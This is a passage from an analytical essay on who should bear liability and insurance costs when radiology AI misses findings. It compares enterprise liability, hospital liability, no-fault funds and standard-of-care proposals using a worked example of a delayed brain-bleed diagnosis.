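A typical American malpractice policy covers claims arising from the physician's professional services, usually regardless of which tools the physician used. Unless the policy specifically excludes AI, it would ordinarily cover the radiologist who ignored the emergency physician's call.

Indemnification clauses are a greater danger, because malpractice policies commonly exclude liability that a physician has taken on only by contract. If a radiology practice has promised to cover the maker's losses, its insurer may refuse to pay. This is perhaps the best practical argument for the AMA's position, since a practice could sign such a clause without realising that its insurance excludes the liability.

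The maker's insurance can have a different gap. Technology companies often buy policies for errors in their products, but these mainly cover customers' financial losses and commonly exclude bodily injury. Such a policy might pay a hospital for revenue lost when the software failed but pay nothing towards the man's disability. A law that requires AI companies to carry insurance should therefore specify cover for injured patients.

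In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for some American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, but not in malpractice policies. Software that drafts the text of radiology reports is generative, while software that only ranks scans is not, so a hospital that uses both should check each of its policies.

Insurers have few claims from which to calculate a premium for AI. Before covering a radiology department, an insurer would want to know which products it uses, whether radiologists read scans before or after seeing the AI's result, whether the department keeps the output, and who has promised to indemnify whom. An insurer might give a discount based on the order of reading, since mock jurors in one small experiment were more lenient towards a radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.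 It would be unwise to set prices on that experiment alone, but an insurer could ask departments to record the order and compare their claims later.

### One enterprise, or one hospital

Benny Chan proposes a more radical division in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (American Journal of Law and Medicine, 2022). Chan argues that AI is too complex, opaque and unpredictable to fit easily into traditional liability rules, and that the distinct but interrelated legal duties of physicians and healthcare organisations add to the difficulty. Chan would treat the doctor, the hospital and the maker as a common enterprise that is strictly and jointly liable. Because liability is strict, the patient need not prove carelessness, and because it is joint, the patient can collect the full amount from any of the three, who then divide it among themselves.

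Schweikart (2021), a researcher at the AMA, had already listed common enterprise liability among the ways the law might evolve, along with legal personhood for AI and a new standard of care. Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of Medtech*, applied common enterprise liability to opaque medical systems that adapt after release.

Under Chan's rule, the man has to show that the software ranked a scan with a bleed as routine and that the delay caused his disability. He can then collect $2 million from whichever member of the enterprise can pay, without having to find out whether the algorithm, the threshold or the staffing was to blame. The rule also gives all three members a reason to reduce misses, since each may have to pay for them.

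Under joint liability, a radiologist who made no mistake is liable for the whole sum, which is the result the AMA wants to prevent. Joint liability also leaves the members of the enterprise to divide the sum among themselves, so a maker with an indemnification clause could still pass its share to the hospital.

Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make the hospital broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system. They emphasise contextual bias, meaning that the same AI can perform very differently from place to place, so someone has to adapt and monitor it locally. If the developer keeps secret the information the hospital needs to do this, liability would shift to the developer.

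This gives each of them a task it can perform. A hospital can count how many bleeds the software ranked as routine, and a developer can disclose what it changed in an update. But the rule covers only negligent injuries, so the man still has to prove that somebody was careless. He gets no compensation if the hospital monitored the software properly and his scan was one of the five bleeds in 50 that the software misses.

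In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, which focuses on radiology, Peter Sie objects that proposals for strict enterprise liability stretch tort principles beyond their limits. According to civil recourse theory, tort law exists to let people who have been wronged hold the wrongdoer to account. On that view, a court should not order a careful radiologist to pay merely because the patient needs money and the radiologist belongs to the enterprise.

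One alternative is a no-fault fund, which pays for certain injuries regardless of who was to blame. New Zealand has such a scheme for injuries from medical treatment, and in return largely bars suits for compensation. A levy on each scan could pay for an American version. An injured patient would probably receive less than a jury would award, but sooner and with more certainty. The fund would still need a test for which late diagnoses count as injuries and which are part of the illness. It would also do little to improve the software unless the levy were higher for products with higher miss rates.

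A proposal from experts at Penn Medicine and Harvard would keep negligence law but change the standard of care. In their example, reported in Health Imaging's *Successful AI in radiology and beyond requires a new standard*, AI interprets the image first and the radiologist reads it second. Once this procedure was the professional norm, a radiologist who followed it would be safer in court. The proposal would not help the man, because everyone in his case followed the procedure. The procedure also reverses the order that protected the radiologist in the mock-juror experiment, and having AI read first exposes the radiologist to automation bias.

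| Proposal | Compensation for the man | Pressure to take care | Likely effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA policy | Good if the hospital pays for required tools without proof of fault, otherwise doubtful | On hospitals and makers, less on physicians | Physicians more willing, hospitals warier of requiring tools |
| Common enterprise | Full, from any member | On all three | Discourages tools that still make mistakes |
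| Hospital enterprise (Price and Cohen) | Only if someone was negligent | On hospitals to monitor and makers to disclose | Favours hospitals able to monitor |
| No-fault fund | Likely, but smaller | Weak without a variable levy | Makes the cost predictable |
| AI reads first | Unlikely | To follow the procedure | Encourages adoption |

Strict liability that applies only to AI could give hospitals a reason not to adopt it, even when it would prevent injuries. Suppose that among 50 patients with bleeds, waiting in an ordinary queue would permanently harm three, and that triage software reduces this to one. If nobody is careless, a hospital without the software pays nothing for its three injured patients, while a hospital that prevents two of those injuries by using it owes $2 million to the remaining patient.

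Legislators could avoid this by making hospitals strictly liable for harmful delays whether or not software was involved, but that would be expensive. They could also compensate a patient only if the software made him wait longer than he would have without it. The worklist's log records when each scan arrived, so an expert could estimate when the radiologist would have reached the man's scan in order of arrival. If that was half past six, the software caused only half an hour of his five-hour delay, and he would have trouble proving that half an hour caused his disability. He would answer that working software would have moved him to the front of the queue. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the choice between them may affect him more than the choice among the five proposals.

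### When no radiologist reads the scan

Each of these proposals assumes that a radiologist eventually looks at the scan. In the man's case, the radiologist read it five hours late but caught the software's mistake. If the software had also written the report, the report would have been negative for bleeding, the emergency physician would probably have sent him home, and nobody would have found the crescent until he collapsed.

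Companies in Europe can already sell software that reports some images on its own. Oxipit's ChestLink obtained European clearance in 2022 to report chest X-rays on which it finds no abnormality, and Vara has since obtained clearance for clearly normal mammograms. Clearance does not override national rules on who must read a scan. In the United States, the established examples are outside radiology. Since 2018, the FDA has authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a specialist's interpretation. Utah has gone further in another part of medicine with a pilot of autonomous prescribing. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* mentions the pilot among the developments to which the AMA has responded.

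Several existing laws assume a human reader. US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Medicare's conditions for hospitals require the radiologist or other practitioner who interpreted a scan to sign the report. State licensing laws generally reserve diagnosis for licensed people. European Union radiation law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical exposure, including evaluating the result. These rules were written without capable machines in mind, and a legislature could change them.

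The AMA wants humans to keep reading scans. In November 2026 it adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence, according to AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* The Texas Medical Association opposes AI as an independent diagnostic tool and asked the AMA to seek similar measures nationally. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* also describes a Texas law under which a qualified human must make any insurer's decision that care is not medically necessary. That law does not regulate who may read a scan. Physicians have a financial interest in rules that require their involvement. Their argument is still serious for head CTs, where a second look can save a life, but it's weaker for screening programmes that have too few radiologists to read every image on time.

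If software reads a scan alone and misses a cancer, the patient has no radiologist to sue, but she can sue the clinic for choosing or monitoring the software badly, or sue the maker. Under the older AMA policy reported in Nashville Medical News, developers of autonomous systems are "in the best position" to manage liability for a misdiagnosis and must accept it. This seems right, because a company that sells software as a replacement for the radiologist can't also blame the radiologist. Digital Diagnostics has already accepted this liability for its eye-disease software. Under Chan's proposal, the clinic and the maker would remain jointly liable. Under Price and Cohen's, the clinic would be liable for negligence unless the maker had withheld information.

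It is less clear which of the software's misses should count. One possible rule is to hold the maker liable whenever a competent radiologist would have found the disease. That gives patients the same protection as before, but software and radiologists can fail on different images. Suppose that among 20,000 women with 100 cancers, radiologists would miss 25, all so faint that competent colleagues often miss them too. The software misses only 20, but three of those are obvious. Its maker therefore faces three strong claims where the radiologists would have faced none, even though the software misses fewer cancers. At $1 million each, those claims add $150 to the cost of every mammogram. The maker would save more money by eliminating the three obvious misses than by finding three more of the faint cancers.
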